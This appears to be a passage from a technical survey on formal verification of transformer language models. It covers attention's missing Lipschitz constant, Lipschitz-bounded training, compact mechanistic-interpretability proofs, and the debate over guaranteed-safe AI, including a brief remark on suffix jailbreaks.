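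The problem is NP-hard when the query and keys vary freely inside boxes, even with two tokens, because the attention score is a product of two unknowns. The error of Ataei's approximate method shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, two standard methods for bounding networks. But the perturbations are small changes to one head's input vectors, and the certificate bounds that head's output, not the model's answer.

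### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole model would remove the need to verify each prompt separately, but dot-product attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose a head receives two tokens, represented by the single numbers a and B, and uses them directly as queries, keys and values. At the first position, the scores are a² and aB. When a = 0, both scores are 0 and the output is the average, B/2. If B is large and a rises to 1/B, the first score stays near 0, the second becomes 1, and B receives about 73% of the weight. The output rises by about 0.23B for an input change of 1/B, and the ratio between these changes grows without limit as B increases.

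| B | Change in a | Change in output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 23.1 | 2,311 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 231 | 231,000 |

The ratio grows with the square of B, so no constant bounds it for every input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) credits the general theorem to a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues and explains that it holds because the text can be any length. The example shows that two tokens are enough if their size is unlimited.

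A real model starts from a finite list of embeddings, so its inputs are bounded. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), attention on bounded inputs has a finite constant, which grows with the square root of the text's length. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, also limits the inputs to later layers. However, it divides by the vector's spread, so it magnifies differences when the spread is close to 0. Implementations add a small number under the square root in this divisor to prevent division by zero, but with the common choice of 10⁻⁵, normalisation can still magnify a difference about 316 times. Real models therefore have a finite constant, but multiplying such factors over dozens of layers makes the bound useless.

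Researchers have designed replacements for the transformer components that lack a finite Lipschitz constant. Attention that scores tokens by the distance between query and key, instead of by their product, has a constant that does not depend on the magnitude of the inputs, though it still grows with the length of the text. LipsFormer replaces all the components without a finite constant. However, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks, and they consider these designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

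### Training transformers with a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept a bound in force throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and divided attention scores by a larger number. They also replaced each layer's usual sum, x + block(x), with a weighted average of the two, and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. A model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token of Shakespeare. Its loss was lower than that of a public baseline, which may have been poorly tuned. The results for 145 million parameters on internet text were much worse:

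| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary transformer) | None | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16, with four times as much training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The large bounds are probably very loose. The largest internal value Newhouse and colleagues observed in the last model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. But a large bound certifies equally little whether or not the model is stable.

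Even the bound of 10 is weak for text, because it limits the root-mean-square change over all the scores, and a single score can change much more. If a token swap moves an embedding by 1 in root-mean-square terms, the bound allows a root-mean-square change of 10 in the scores. If all of that change fell on one of 50,000 scores, that score would move by about 2,236. Token swaps also can't be made as small as pixel changes, because each swap moves the embedding at least as far as the nearest other token.

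### Proofs that cover every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a lower limit on the share of all possible inputs that a small transformer gets right. The model has one attention head and no other hidden layer. It reads k whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Stability would be the wrong requirement for this task, since replacing one number with a larger one can change the correct answer.

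For k = 4 there are 16.8 million lists, and a program can check them all. Shorter proofs use mechanistic interpretability, which means working out the algorithm a network has learned. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the output is a weighted average. The model is right on a list if it is right whenever the list's largest and last numbers are combined with copies of just one other number from the list. The proof therefore checks only lists with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst order. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its k-th power. Faster proofs, which Gross and colleagues call sub-cubic, also treat parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst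 for each. The table gives averages over 151 trained models, with the approximate number of arithmetic operations in brackets.

| k | Possible lists | Trying every list | Cubic proof | Sub-cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 99.9% (2⁴⁷) | 95.3% (2²⁵) | 70.2% (2²¹) |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | Not run (2⁵⁴) | 94.1% (2²⁶) | 70.5% (2²²) |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | Not run (2⁸⁶) | 91.4% (2²⁸) | 67.4% (2²³) |
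| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | Not run (2¹⁴⁸) | 88.4% (2²⁹) | 56.1% (2²⁴) |

The proof for k = 20 took less than two minutes, although trying every list would need about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3. This is evidence that a proof can cover an extremely large text domain. The proof depends on knowing the right answer for every input and on understanding nearly everything the model does.

The vocabulary is a harder obstacle than the length. With 50,000 tokens instead of 64, a cubic proof would have to consider about 10¹⁴ triples, and faster proofs give much weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues trace part of this weakening to small leftovers in the weights with no pattern they could describe. In one matrix the main component is about 600 times as large as the next, but the matrix is a product of several others, and assuming that the leftovers in each combine in the worst way gives an error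 limit orders of magnitude above the true error. Multiplying layer norms gives a loose bound for the same reason. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models.

### Is a guarantee for a general model a reasonable aim?

Gross and colleagues argue that increasingly capable models will need compact proofs of their behaviour over all inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a broader programme. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee covers the consequences of the system's answers, so changing "now" to "not" may change the answer as long as neither answer causes harm.

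The collision-avoidance proof by Irfan and colleagues already takes this form, with equations of motion as the world model, but it no longer guaranteed the minimum separation once the turn rates could vary slightly. Under the proposal, a world model is expected to be incomplete but must be detailed enough for the specification and the setting in which the system operates.

Sceptics object that nobody can write the specification for a general assistant. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself says that a rule against causing harm could become a formal specification *if* we had formal definitions of harm and of causation. For aircraft, harm can be defined as a distance in feet, but in a conversation about medicine, the same sentence may help one reader and injure another, depending on facts that the prompt doesn't contain. Faster verifiers wouldn't supply those facts. Bloomfield and colleagues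 raised the same difficulty for vision networks in cars.

One simple substitute is to require a model that refuses a request to also refuse that request followed by any other text. This would rule out jailbreaks that add a suffix, but it would also make the model refuse when the added text is "Never mind. What is the capital of France?" Exempting such cases requires deciding which suffixes withdraw the request, which again depends on what the text means.

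The two sides disagree less when the guarantee covers what a model produces instead of the model itself. A language model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. Once a small checker has verified the proof, the guarantee holds for every input to the program, however unstable the language model is. This works for tasks whose requirements people can state, such as sorting a list or keeping two aircraft apart, but it provides no whole-domain guarantee for open-ended conversation.
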